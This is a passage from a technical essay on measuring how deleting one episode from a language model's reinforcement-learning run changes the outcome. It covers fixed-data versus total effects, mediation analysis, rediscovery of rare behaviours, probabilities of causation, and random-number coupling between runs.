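The proof considers a case where the first update has brought the learner to even odds, the second step size $\eta$ is above 1, arm 1 always gives a reward, and arm 0 almost always does. The step size must be above 1 because, at even odds, a rewarded pull multiplies a small gap in log-odds between two learners by $1-\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.5, half the gap remains. If $\eta$ is 1.5, the factor is −0.5, so the learner that started the second round behind finishes ahead.

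The altered learner overtakes the other only after a rewarded pull of arm 0. If arm 0 gives no reward, neither learner updates and the altered learner stays behind. The arms must be almost equally good for this failure to be rare enough not to outweigh the overtaking. With a step size of 1.5, the formulas in the proof give a reversal for small changes in weight when arm 0 gives a reward more than about 83% of the time. For full deletion, the threshold is about 85%. Changing the step size does little to relax the condition. Even at the best step size, close to 1.55, arm 0 must still give a reward about 83% of the time.

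Throughout this range, the total effect of learning from a rewarded pull of arm 1 is to make the learner favour arm 1, as one would expect. Only the fixed-data effect changes sign.

The verbal explanation in Rege's paper uses a different example from the proof. In the explanation, the learner pulls the worse arm, receives a reward of zero and shifts towards the better arm. On this account, deleting the episode leaves the learner worse off, which a replay of fixed data would miss. But the paper's update rule multiplies the step by the reward, so a reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged. The fixed-data effect and the total effect of deleting that episode would therefore both be zero. The proof starts from a reward of 1 on the better arm, and importance weighting causes the reversal.

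This mistake does not affect the theorem, but the theorem does not establish the self-correction story, which would require an update rule that learns from failures. GRPO is one such rule, since a failed answer in a group with some successes has a negative advantage. Suppose an early answer mentions a goblin and earns a high reward for other reasons. The policy then mentions goblins more often, a grader penalizes those answers, and the policy learns to avoid creatures in general. Without the early answer, the policy might never have mentioned goblins often enough to learn this, and might have ended up mentioning creatures more. A replay would miss this effect, because the altered policy would still train on all the penalized goblin answers that the original policy wrote. This kind of reversal seems more plausible for a language model than the one in the bandit, but Rege's theorem does not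 cover it.

The reversal in the bandit is also harder to produce with the plain policy gradient, which does not divide by the probability of the action. For a learner whose only parameter is the log-odds of arm 1, the same calculation at even odds gives a factor of $1-\eta/4$, so the step size must exceed 4 for the learner that starts behind to finish ahead. The theorem therefore proves that a reversal is possible but gives little indication of how common reversals are in practice. Liu and colleagues call the two parts of the slope the optimization effect and the sampling effect. They found the sampling effect to be small in their tests, but note that this may not always hold.

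### The same split in medicine

Epidemiologists studied this problem long before language models were trained on their own rollouts. A treatment can affect a patient both directly and through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) examines when an experiment can separate the two effects. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives definitions that also work when the effects are not additive.

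Pearl writes $Y_{x,Z_{x^*}}$ for the outcome when the treatment is $x$ but the mediator $Z$ takes the value it would have had under the reference treatment $x^*$. The natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect are

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{NDE} &= \mathbb{E}[Y_{x,Z_{x^*}}]-\mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}],\\ \mathrm{NIE} &= \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,Z_x}]-\mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}].\end{aligned}$$

Let $x^*$ mean keeping the episode, $x$ mean removing it, and the mediator $Z$ be all the later rollouts. The natural direct effect is then the average fixed-data effect, and the natural indirect effect is the data-shift term. The effect of deleting the episode from one particular saved run corresponds to what Pearl calls a controlled direct effect, in which the experimenter sets $Z$ to a chosen value. The natural direct effect averages these controlled effects over the values $Z$ would take under $x^*$.

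Direct and indirect effects with opposite signs are not unusual in this field. Pearl discusses a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis (blood clots). The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis, so its indirect effect is to lower that risk. The total effect depends on how likely the women taking the pill would be to become pregnant without it.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not in general. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives the example of a drug that activates a protein and then works with it to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein has any effect alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero and the whole benefit comes from the interaction. Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, review a decomposition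 by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele in which this term is called the mediated interaction. The mediated interaction has the same form as the third line of the deletion formula.

Researchers who want only two parts have to assign the interaction to one of them. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes both options, using "pure" for an effect that leaves the interaction out and "total" for one that includes it. In the bandit, the choice changes the sign of the direct effect:

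| Effect | Terms included | Value in the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct | Fixed-data effect | +0.012 |
| Total indirect | Data shift and interaction | −0.235 |
| Total direct | Fixed-data effect and interaction | −0.002 |
| Pure indirect | Data shift | −0.221 |

An engineer would measure the total direct effect by holding fixed the later data of the *alternative* run instead of the baseline run. In the right-hand column of the four averages, which shows this case, removing the first update lowers the outcome from 0.2907 to 0.2883. So even the sign of the effect with later data held fixed can depend on which run supplied the data.

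Terminology differs between papers, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Pearl's natural indirect effect excludes the interaction, but Gao and colleagues use the same name for the version that includes it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which applies mediation analysis to the individual decisions of AI agents, measures the direct effect by keeping all later actions as the agent originally took them. It subtracts this from the total effect and calls the remainder the mediated effect, which therefore includes any interaction.

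In medicine, these quantities are hard to measure even with a randomized trial. Pearl considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. To find the natural direct effect, a doctor would have to give each patient the drug and the amount of aspirin that patient would have taken without the drug. This generally requires observing the same patient with and without the drug. Robins and Greenland show that, if the treatment and the mediator interact, even a trial that randomizes both the treatment and an intervention to block the mediator cannot separate the direct and indirect effects.

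Training runs avoid this obstacle because an experimenter can restore the same learner at the fork repeatedly. To estimate all three terms, the experimenter continues the baseline run and the alternative run with fresh rollouts, saves both sets, and then trains each version of the learner on the other's rollouts. Averaging each of the four runs over many repetitions estimates the same four cells as in the bandit. These last two runs need no new sampling, but the experimenter has to decide how they handle the stored probabilities, since that choice can change the fixed-data effect. Estimating the total effect requires only the two runs with fresh rollouts, so it doesn't depend on this choice.

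Sometimes the fixed-data effect is the right quantity to measure. Liu and colleagues use their scores in a training method that runs for up to five rounds, discards the records that appear harmful, returns to the start and retrains on the remaining saved rollouts. The learner collects no new data in response to the deletions during those rounds, so the fixed-data effect describes what the deletions do. Once the method collects fresh rollouts, the data-shift term matters again.

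## How one episode's effect grows or fades over later rounds

The bandit in the previous section had only one later round. A language model's training run may have hundreds, and the changed policy can collect different rollouts in each. For a small change in the episode's weight, the gap between the total effect and the average fixed-data effect is the data-shift term. Rege splits this term into one contribution per round.

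### What each later round contributes

Let $t$ be the round with the episode and $T$ the last round. The gap is

$$\sum_{s=t+1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[\Xi_s], \qquad \Xi_s=\sum_{z}\big(\nabla_\theta K_s^{\theta}(z)^\top\,\Gamma_s\big)\,\big(V_{s+1}(z)-V_s\big),$$

where $z$ runs over the data that round $s$ could collect. $\Gamma_s$ is how far the learner's state at the start of round $s$ moves per unit of the episode's weight, if the data up to then stay the same. Multiplying it by the gradient of the interaction law $K_s$ gives the resulting change in the probability of $z$. $V_{s+1}(z)$ is the baseline run's expected final outcome once it has collected $z$, and $V_s$ is the expected outcome just before round $s$. The expectation averages over what the baseline run might have collected between the fork and round $s$.

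A round therefore contributes nothing if any one of three factors is zero. In the case of the early goblin answer, later updates may already have erased the change it made to the policy, so that $\Gamma_s$ is zero. The change may survive in the parameters without affecting what the policy writes on that round's prompts. Or the policy may mention goblins more often in that round, but later training removes the habit, so the extra mentions don't affect the final model.

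The size of a round's contribution is at most the product of three numbers: the length of $\Gamma_s$, the largest amount of probability that can shift between possible rollouts per unit of movement in the learner's state, and the difference between the best and worst values of $V_{s+1}$. Suppose the last two never exceed $\ell_s$ and $d_s$. Suppose also that the episode's own update moves the state by at most $a$ per unit of weight, and that the update in round $u$ multiplies an existing difference between two learners by at most $m_u$. The whole gap is then at most

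$$\sum_{s=t+1}^{T} a\,\big(m_{t+1}m_{t+2}\cdots m_{s-1}\big)\,\ell_s d_s,$$

where the term for the first later round has no multipliers $m$. The multipliers matter most in a long run. If the other quantities are constant, 50 later rounds give a bound of about 10 times $a\ell d$ when each update shrinks differences by 10%, 50 times when updates preserve them, and about 1,160 times when each update enlarges them by 10%. These are worst cases. The bound adds up the sizes of the contributions, whereas the actual contributions can have opposite signs and cancel.

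For small changes in weight, the stagewise sum also gives the exact error from letting the altered policy shape the data for only $L$ rounds. The contributions from all later rounds add up to that error. Running this shorter version would require two learners training on the same data, one with the episode and one without. The learner without it would supply the rollouts for the first $L$ rounds, and the learner with it would supply the rest. This doesn't save any sampling, and choosing $L$ in advance requires bounds on all three factors, which would be hard to obtain for a language model.

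### How far a small learning rate helps

Rege works out the bound for the two-armed bandit with importance weighting. It requires the probability of each arm to stay between $c$ and $1-c$, and every step size $\eta$ to be at most $c/(1-c)$. This rules out the sign reversal in the previous section, which needed a step size above 1. If the outcome measure changes by at most $L_F$ per unit of probability, and $n$ rounds follow the one with the episode, the gap is at most

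$$\frac{L_F}{16c^3}\,n\,\eta_t\,\big(\eta_{t+1}+\eta_{t+2}+\dots+\eta_T\big).$$

With a constant learning rate, this bound becomes $L_F n^2\eta^2/16c^3$. One factor of $n$ counts the rounds in which the two learners may sample differently. The other comes from how far the policy can move over those rounds, which limits how much their outcomes can differ. The fixed-data effect can be as large as $L_F\eta/4c$. It shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, while the bound on the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so for a fixed number of rounds, the fixed-data effect is a good approximation when the learning rate is small enough.

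With probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, a step size of 0.01 and $L_F=1$, the gap after one later round is at most about 0.0008, while the largest possible fixed-data effect is 0.0125. The bound on the gap grows to 0.0125 after four later rounds and 0.078 after ten. By then it is six times the largest fixed-data effect and no longer guarantees even that the two effects have the same sign. Lowering the step size does not help if the run becomes longer to compensate, because halving the step size and doubling the number of rounds leaves the bound unchanged but halves the largest fixed-data effect.

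The true gap can be far below the bound. Suppose both arms always give a reward, and the learner, at even odds, pulls arm 1 with a step size of 0.01. This pull raises its log-odds of choosing arm 1 by 0.02. When the learner chooses its own later pulls, importance weighting makes the average change in log-odds the same at every probability, so the 0.02 difference persists on average. When the later pulls are fixed, each one closes an average of 1% of the difference between the two learners. Using the slopes at full weight, the effects on the final probability of arm 1 are roughly as follows.

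| Later rounds | Total effect of the pull | Average fixed-data effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 |
| 10 | 0.0050 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.0049 | 0.0018 | 0.003 |

After ten rounds the gap is about 160 times smaller than the bound. But the gap keeps growing, and after 100 rounds a replay would miss almost two thirds of the effect. In this bandit, the fixed-data effect is accurate as long as the number of later rounds is well below $1/\eta$.

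The guarantee is weakest for rare behaviours because of the $c^3$ in the denominator. If an arm's probability can fall to 0.001, the step size must be below 0.000004 for the bound to be smaller than the largest fixed-data effect, even with a single later round. This limits the guarantee's use because a rare success is the kind of episode an engineer might suspect of having changed a whole run. The theorem also does not cover language models.

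### Discovery and redundancy

Suppose a behaviour appears in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts, a round has 512 rollouts, and one rewarded appearance is enough for the policy to learn the behaviour. An experimenter deletes the first rewarded appearance, which was the only one in its batch. The chance that the altered run produces another in the next round is

$$1-0.999^{512}\approx 40\%,$$

and over ten rounds it is $1-0.999^{5120}\approx 99.4\%$. On average, the behaviour returns after two and a half rounds.

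Let the outcome measure be 1 if the final policy has the behaviour and 0 otherwise. With ten rounds left, the total effect of deleting the episode is only −0.006. The effect is small because another episode would have taken its place, even if every later instance of the behaviour in the baseline run descends from the deleted episode.

The total effect is larger near the end of training, at −0.60 with one round left. More realistically, a newly learned behaviour needs time to spread. If it needs five rounds, an episode with fifteen rounds left still has a total effect of only −0.006, because there are ten rounds in which another episode could discover the same behaviour in time. An episode with exactly five rounds left has an effect of −1, because any later discovery would come too late to spread. With four rounds left the effect is zero, because the episode itself comes too late. A single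 discovery is therefore decisive only in the last few rounds from which it can still spread.

Replaying the saved rollouts can understate or overstate the episode's effect here. The saved rounds contain many instances of the behaviour, produced by a policy that had already learned it. If the altered learner trains on them at full weight, it picks up the behaviour at once, so the episode seems unimportant even when the altered run would probably never have found the behaviour. If the replay uses the stored probabilities, these instances get very small weights and the learner may fail to learn the behaviour. The episode then seems essential, although another one would almost certainly have taken its place in some cases.

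Success rates of this order occur in practice. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small language model answered only 0.08% of grade-school mathematics questions correctly under one prompt format. At that rate, all eight answers in a GRPO group would be wrong 99.4% of the time, so only about 40 of the 6,400 groups in a 200-step run would provide a learning signal. Deleting one success would leave about 39 others, if the success rate stayed the same. Another prompt format raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups would provide a learning signal and many other successes could substitute for a deleted one.

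These averages hide differences between questions. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers per prompt per step on 64,000 mathematics prompts and found that many prompts got no correct answers for long stretches of training. They also trained a model on 4,500 prompts that had never produced a correct answer, sampling 32 answers for each. Its accuracy on other mathematics tests declined during training, which they attribute to overfitting to the few prompts it could solve. If a skill can only be learned from one such prompt, the relevant probability is the chance of solving that prompt multiplied by how often it comes up.

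The model also assumes that one success is enough. GRPO does give a lone success a large advantage. *ThinkPrior* (2026) shows that the squared advantages in a group add up to the same total whether one answer is correct or half of them are. With one correct answer in eight, that answer accounts for seven eighths of the total, and its advantage is 2.65 times that of each correct answer in an evenly split group. But a rare solution gets no extra advantage over common correct solutions in the same group, since all correct answers there have the same advantage. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found, in formal theorem proving, that GRPO mainly reinforced solutions that were already likely and did little to reinforce rare correct ones. The first appearance of a rare solution among common ones may therefore teach the policy very little, in which case deleting that episode would have little effect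 even if the solution never appeared again.

### When exploration narrows

In the example so far, the behaviour's probability stays at 1 in 1,000 until the altered run produces another episode with the behaviour. But the run keeps training in the meantime, and each update that favours other behaviours may make this one rarer. The table gives the chance that the behaviour has still not reappeared.

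| Change in its probability each round | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 22% | 0.6% |
| Falls by 10% | 60% | 25% | 4% |
| Falls by 30% | 60% | 33% | 19% |
| Halves | 60% | 41% | 36% |

If the probability halves every round, there is a 36% chance that the behaviour never returns, however long training lasts. The deleted episode then has a large total effect, even if it came at the start of a long run.

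Policies often narrow during reinforcement learning. Researchers track this with entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the extreme case, entropy collapse. In one run reported in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped exploring.

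That is a fall of about 0.4% per step. If the behaviour's probability fell at the same rate, a 1-in-1,000 behaviour would still almost certainly return within ten rounds. For a 1-in-100,000 behaviour, the chance of not seeing it again in 250 rounds would rise from 28% to 44%. But entropy is an average over all tokens, and one behaviour can disappear much faster than the average falls. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses this as a competition between strategies. Under GRPO and two of its variants, a strategy that gains an advantage becomes more probable, which increases its advantage further and suppresses the other strategies.

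Group size affects how much probability rare solutions lose. *F-GRPO* (2026) took correct solutions that a 7-billion-parameter model rarely wrote before training and measured how much less likely they became. The loss was smallest with groups of two, larger with groups of 32 and largest with groups of eight. This may be because a group of two rarely contains both a success and a failure, so it rarely changes the policy, while a group of 32 is more likely than a group of eight to include the rare solution and reinforce it. If so, a policy trained with groups of eight, a common size, would be slow to recover a rare solution it has lost.

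*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* also found that a policy's performance can keep improving without the policy narrowing, or losing entropy, and that entropy is a poor guide to performance on most benchmarks. A falling entropy curve alone therefore does not show that early episodes were decisive. A better check is to sample from the altered policy some rounds after the fork and estimate how often it still produces the behaviour.

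### When several answers are equally good

In the rediscovery model, the effect fades because the reward favours one behaviour and both runs eventually reach it. If several behaviours earn the same reward, nothing makes the two runs converge. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares this to a Pólya urn, where someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, so colours drawn early become more likely later. The colours stand for different correct solutions to one problem. Even if the policy starts out equally likely to produce each solution, a finite batch will usually contain more of some than of others.

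An urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each drawn ball is returned with another of the same color. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the expected share of red is 2/3. Deleting the added ball before the later draws lowers that expected share to 1/2, a drop of 1/6 whether 10 or 10,000 draws follow. If the later draws stay as they were, deleting the ball lowers the share by an average of only 0.003 after 100 of them, so almost all of the total effect comes from changes in the later draws.

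An episode's effect also depends on when it occurs. With 51 balls of each colour in the urn, deleting the addition of a red ball lowers the expected final share of red by only 0.005, partly because each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills up. Training a policy with a constant learning rate has no such built-in decline, so later episodes could have larger effects than they do in the urn. However, GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers that are all correct, so it reinforces chance differences between correct solutions only on prompts that the policy sometimes gets wrong.

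*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) simulates a related case, in which the model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The simulated model starts with exactly balanced preferences, so only sampling noise can push it towards collapse, where it gives the same answer to most problems. Such runs are sensitive to chance early on, but the noise comes from many samples, so deleting any one of them may still change little.

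### Effects that change sign with the horizon in LunarLander

Liu and colleagues show two LunarLander samples that were harmful over a short horizon but useful over a longer one. The horizon is the number of training rounds over which they follow a sample's effect. Each sample is a single time step, not a whole episode, and each round collects 1,024 of them.

It is not clear whether the later rollouts were resampled in the LunarLander experiment. Liu and colleagues say they removed the sample and measured the change in the outcome, and they cite their definition of RL-LOO, which includes changes in later sampling, but they do not describe a rerun procedure. The tests they explicitly describe as using fresh rollouts were in Ant, HalfCheetah and FrozenLake. A separate comparison over horizons of one to five rounds kept the rollouts fixed, as did the group's earlier workshop paper, *Non-Local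 Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*.

If the LunarLander rollouts were fixed, the change of sign came from how later updates built on the sample, not from the data-shift term. The outcome measure may also contribute, because it is based on the policy at the end of the horizon. A longer horizon therefore changes the measure as well as the amount of training, and a step could look harmful when measured with an early policy but useful when measured with a better one. Measuring each policy's expected return directly at every horizon would separate the two explanations.

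Their filtering method gives a rough idea of how far ahead it is worth looking. In Ant and HalfCheetah, they tried horizons of 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10 rounds. Results improved up to a horizon of about five rounds, then levelled off or became slightly worse. Effects may still last longer than five rounds, because this pattern could come from retraining on saved rollouts. The longer the horizon, the less these rollouts resemble those the retrained policy would have collected.

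## What the effect means when the two runs share no later data

The baseline run and the alternative run each sample their own rollouts, so they soon have no later data in common. By the end of training, no answer in one run corresponds to any answer in the other, which makes it less obvious what "would have happened without this episode" means.

Saying that an episode had an effect could mean that, without it, the average outcome would have been different, the spread of likely outcomes would have been different, or this particular trained model would have turned out differently. The total effect is the change in the average outcome. Repeated runs from the fork can also show the spread, but they cannot show whether one particular model would have turned out differently, which is often what people want to know when they ask whether an episode caused a habit.

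### The average and the spread

Suppose an engineer continues training from the fork 1,000 times with the early goblin answer and 1,000 times without it. The goblin habit emerges in 700 of the runs with the answer and 400 of the runs without it. If the outcome measure is 1 when the habit emerges and 0 otherwise, the total effect of removing the answer is −0.30. This effect describes what training from that fork tends to produce, not any one of the 2,000 models.

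The average can also stay the same when the results of individual runs change a lot. Suppose every run with the episode produces a model that mentions goblins in 10% of its answers. Without the episode, half the runs end at 0% and half at 20%. The total effect is zero, but removing the episode makes the result of training much less predictable. This would matter to a company that could accept 10% but not 20%.

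*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) defines influence in a way that captures such changes. It treats training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset, and asks how removing an example changes the distribution of outcomes. It suggests three measures of the change: the difference in means, the increase in variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the outcomes of one set of runs would have to move to match those of the other. In the example above, the mean stays the same, the standard deviation rises from 0 to 10 percentage points, and the Wasserstein distance is 10 points.

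Removing a real training example can mainly change how much results vary between runs, rather than their average. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. Ranking the points by average effect put a different one first. They also predicted that removing certain images of handwritten digits would make a measurement vary less between runs without changing its mean much, and retraining confirmed this. These experiments used fixed datasets, so the randomness came from the initial parameters and the choice of batches. Reinforcement learning adds randomness from sampling rollouts, but the definition still applies.

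If the outcome is yes or no, the rates of 70% and 40% already determine the whole distribution. An engineer who cares about the spread needs to record a graded measure, such as the share of answers that mention goblins.

### Why repeated runs cannot settle what happened to one model

We can ask whether one of the 700 models that have the habit would have lacked it without the early goblin answer. In *Probabilities of Causation*, first published in 2000, Tian and Pearl (2013) study the probability that the answer to such a question is yes. They call it the *probability of necessity*, which is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both did occur.

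To see what the rates of 70% and 40% imply, imagine a complete list of the chance events after the fork, and suppose that each possible list settles whether the habit emerges with the episode and whether it emerges without it. Let $a$ be the share of lists for which the habit emerges either way. Then it emerges only with the episode in a share $0.70-a$, only without it in a share $0.40-a$, and in neither case in the remaining $a-0.10$. None of these shares can be negative, so $a$ must lie between 0.10 and 0.40. The probability of necessity is

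$$\frac{0.70-a}{0.70},$$

which lies between $0.30/0.70\approx 43\%$ and $0.60/0.70\approx 86\%$.

| How the outcomes pair up | Habit either way | Only with the episode | Only without it | Neither | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much overlap as possible | 40% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 43% |
| Independent | 28% | 42% | 12% | 18% | 60% |
| As little overlap as possible | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0% | 86% |

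All three rows fit the 2,000 runs equally well. Another million runs would measure the 70% and the 40% more precisely but would not help to choose between the rows. In general, if the outcome has probability $p_1$ with the episode and $p_0$ without it, the bounds are

$$\frac{\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)}{p_1}\;\le\;\text{probability of necessity}\;\le\;\frac{\min(p_1,\;1-p_0)}{p_1}.$$

Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions or other kinds of data. The formula requires the episode's presence to be unrelated to later chance events, which is true here because the experimenter decides which runs leave the episode out.

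The range depends on how often the habit emerges with and without the episode. If it never emerged without the episode, the probability of necessity would be 100%. If it emerged half the time either way, the probability could be anything from 0 to 100%. An episode with no total effect might therefore have made no difference to any run, or it might have caused the habit in half of the runs and prevented it in the other half.

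Courts face the same problem when a patient sues over a drug. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held the maker responsible if the drug more than doubles the risk of harm, which means the probability that the drug was necessary for the harm has a lower bound above 50%. The early goblin answer raises the risk of the habit by a factor of 1.75, so its lower bound is below 50%. The engineer therefore cannot tell whether the answer was more likely than not necessary for the habit.

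Data from outside the experiment can sometimes help. In a hypothetical lawsuit from Tian and Pearl, 1.6% of patients die in a clinical trial when given the drug and 1.4% when not, so the lower bound is only 12.5%. Among patients who choose for themselves, 0.2% of users and 2.8% of non-users die. Together, the two sets of figures imply that every user who died would have survived without the drug, because the terminally ill patients had all avoided it. A training run offers no such second source. Later luck doesn't affect whether the episode enters the batch, so runs outside the experiment would show the same 70%.

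One could instead assume that removing the episode never causes the habit. This assumption, called monotonicity, selects the first row of the table and gives exactly 43%. It is reasonable for some poisons but hard to defend for a training run, where an early goblin answer can lead to penalties that later suppress the habit.

Information about the circumstances of each run can also narrow the range. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows this for measured background variables. Suppose each run draws its prompts in a random order. Under half of the orders, the habit emerges in 100% of runs with the episode and 80% without it, and under the other half in 40% and 0%. The overall rates are still 70% and 40%, but the probability of necessity is now exactly 43%. If the rates were instead 100% and 0% under half of the orders, and 40% and 80% under the rest, the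 probability would lie between 71% and 86%. The fork procedure already keeps the order of prompts the same, so knowing the order can't narrow its range further. Most of the remaining randomness comes from sampling the answers.

Researchers are still extending these bounds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds by using partial knowledge of how the variables affect one another. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove the best possible bounds for outcomes with more than two values, such as how often a model mentions goblins (never, sometimes or constantly).

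### What happens if the two runs share random numbers

A training run has an apparent advantage over a patient because its chance events come from a random number generator. An engineer can rerun the training without the episode, starting the generator from the same number (the seed). Sharing random numbers between two runs in this way is a form of *coupling*.

Giving both runs the same random numbers works well at first. The sampler uses these numbers to choose each token according to the policy's probabilities, so two policies with nearly the same probabilities will usually choose the same token. Many answers in round 4 will therefore begin identically in both runs.

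However, once one token differs, the policies are continuing different texts. Suppose the shared numbers produce a different token only once in every 1,000. A 500-token answer is then identical in both runs 61% of the time, but the chance that all 64 answers in a batch are identical is about one in $10^{14}$. The next update will differ because of both the changed answers and the deletion, and the differences will accumulate over later updates.

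A small early change can quickly make two runs diverge. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) had a model write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and ends up with nothing. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and generated the rest again with the same random numbers. The new story began with the same words, but Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back.

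In a training run, the policy's parameters change too. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* by editing one fact in a language model, so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. They then regenerated continuations of random Wikipedia sentences, using random numbers consistent with the original text. The sentences had nothing to do with the Louvre, yet the continuations changed by 10–15% in edit distance. The continuations were at most 25 tokens long, far shorter than a typical reasoning rollout.

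After the texts diverge, the same seed no longer produces the same chance events, partly because an extra token in one run's answer shifts every later random draw by one place. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this shift by storing the random number generator's state for each token position, and a trainer could similarly label its random numbers by round, prompt, answer and position.

The harder problem is that a token can mean different things in different contexts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that sees a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene a lion approaches, and option 2 is to face it. Random numbers that made "2" more likely in the first scene also make it more likely in the second, so a cautious choice can become a reckless one. Pona and colleagues suggest matching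 actions by meaning, for example as cautious or courageous. This makes the pairs more sensible, but somebody has to choose the categories, and that choice can change which actions are paired.

### How the sampler determines the answer

Even for a single token, "the same luck" has no unique meaning. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show this with four options whose probabilities change:

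| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Altered probability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A simple sampler lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the one where a random number lands. Suppose it originally picked option 2, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.50. With the altered probabilities, the same number lands on option 3. But if the sampler had placed option 4 before option 3, the number would land on option 4. Both samplers produce every option with the correct probability, so no amount of data could show which counterfactual is right.

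The first result is also odd, since option 3 has become less likely while option 2 is exactly as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition that rules this out, called counterfactual stability: the choice may switch from one option to another only if the other's probability has risen relative to the first's. One sampler that satisfies it is the Gumbel-max rule, which draws a separate random number $g_i$ for each option from a bell-like, lopsided distribution named after Gumbel, and picks

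$$\arg\max_i\,(\log p_i + g_i).$$

In the example, this rule keeps option 2 about 77% of the time and otherwise switches to option 4. Stability is an assumption about which counterfactuals are sensible, and Oberst and Sontag stress that data cannot test it.

In a training run, unlike in medicine, there is a fact about which sampler was used. PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, uses a form of the Gumbel-max rule by default, according to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025). If the hardware behaves identically each time, rerunning the training with the same seed has a definite result, but that result depends on software details unrelated to the episode. Using another sampler, or assigning random numbers to answers differently, would leave every probability in training unchanged but could reverse the conclusion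 about a particular model.

The Gumbel-max rule does not settle the 43% to 86% range either. For a single choice between two tokens, with probabilities of 70% and 40%, the rule implies the first row of the table, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues show. But a habit emerges from millions of token choices and many updates. Stability at every token does not guarantee that removing the episode can never cause the habit, so the figure for the whole run could still fall anywhere in the range.

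The total effect avoids this difficulty. Let $F_{\text{alt}}$ and $F_{\text{base}}$ be the outcomes of the two runs. Whatever the coupling,

$$\mathbb{E}[F_{\text{alt}}-F_{\text{base}}]=\mathbb{E}[F_{\text{alt}}]-\mathbb{E}[F_{\text{base}}],$$

and the right-hand side does not depend on how the runs pair up. All three rows of the earlier table give a total effect of −0.30. A good coupling can reduce the number of runs needed to measure it, but cannot change its value.

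Statistics about pairs, by contrast, depend on how the two runs are coupled. The share of pairs in which removing the episode also removes the habit is 30%, 42% or 60%, depending on the row. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example in which three language models compete in pairs, and the one with the lowest average win rate under independent sampling has the highest under coupled sampling. A claim such as "deletion reduced goblins in 60% of pairs" therefore means little unless it specifies the coupling.

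### Credit for what later episodes taught

A common objection to the total effect is that it includes what the model learned from other episodes. Suppose an early answer opens with a joke and gets a high reward. The policy starts joking more, some of the later jokes involve goblins, and a grader happens to score those highly. Removing the early answer lowers the chance that the model develops a habit of mentioning goblins from 70% to 40%. But the early answer never mentioned goblins, so it seems more natural to say that the model learned the habit from the later jokes.

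The objection is right about the word "learned". The policy learned the habit from the later answers, which the early answer made possible. But the total effect is still correct, because it measures only what removing the early answer would do, and without that answer many of the later jokes would not have existed.

Total effects can add up to more than the total change in behavior, so they aren't shares of credit. For example, removing the later goblin jokes might also lower the rate from 70% to 40%. The early answer and the later jokes would then each have an effect of −30 points, even though the habit became only 30 points more likely in total.

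The fixed-data effect is only a rough guide to what the policy learned directly from an episode because, as Liu and colleagues note, an episode's effects on later updates and on later data are entangled.

### Why effects do not add up

The separate effects of episodes in a single batch also don't always sum to their joint effect. Suppose round 3 contains two goblin answers. If either one is enough to raise the chance of the habit from 40% to 70%, removing one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the chance by 30 points. An engineer who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. If the rise instead requires both answers, removing either one lowers the chance by the full 30 points.

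| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either answer is enough | 0 | 0 | −30 points | −15 points |
| Both answers are necessary | −30 points | −30 points | −30 points | −15 points |

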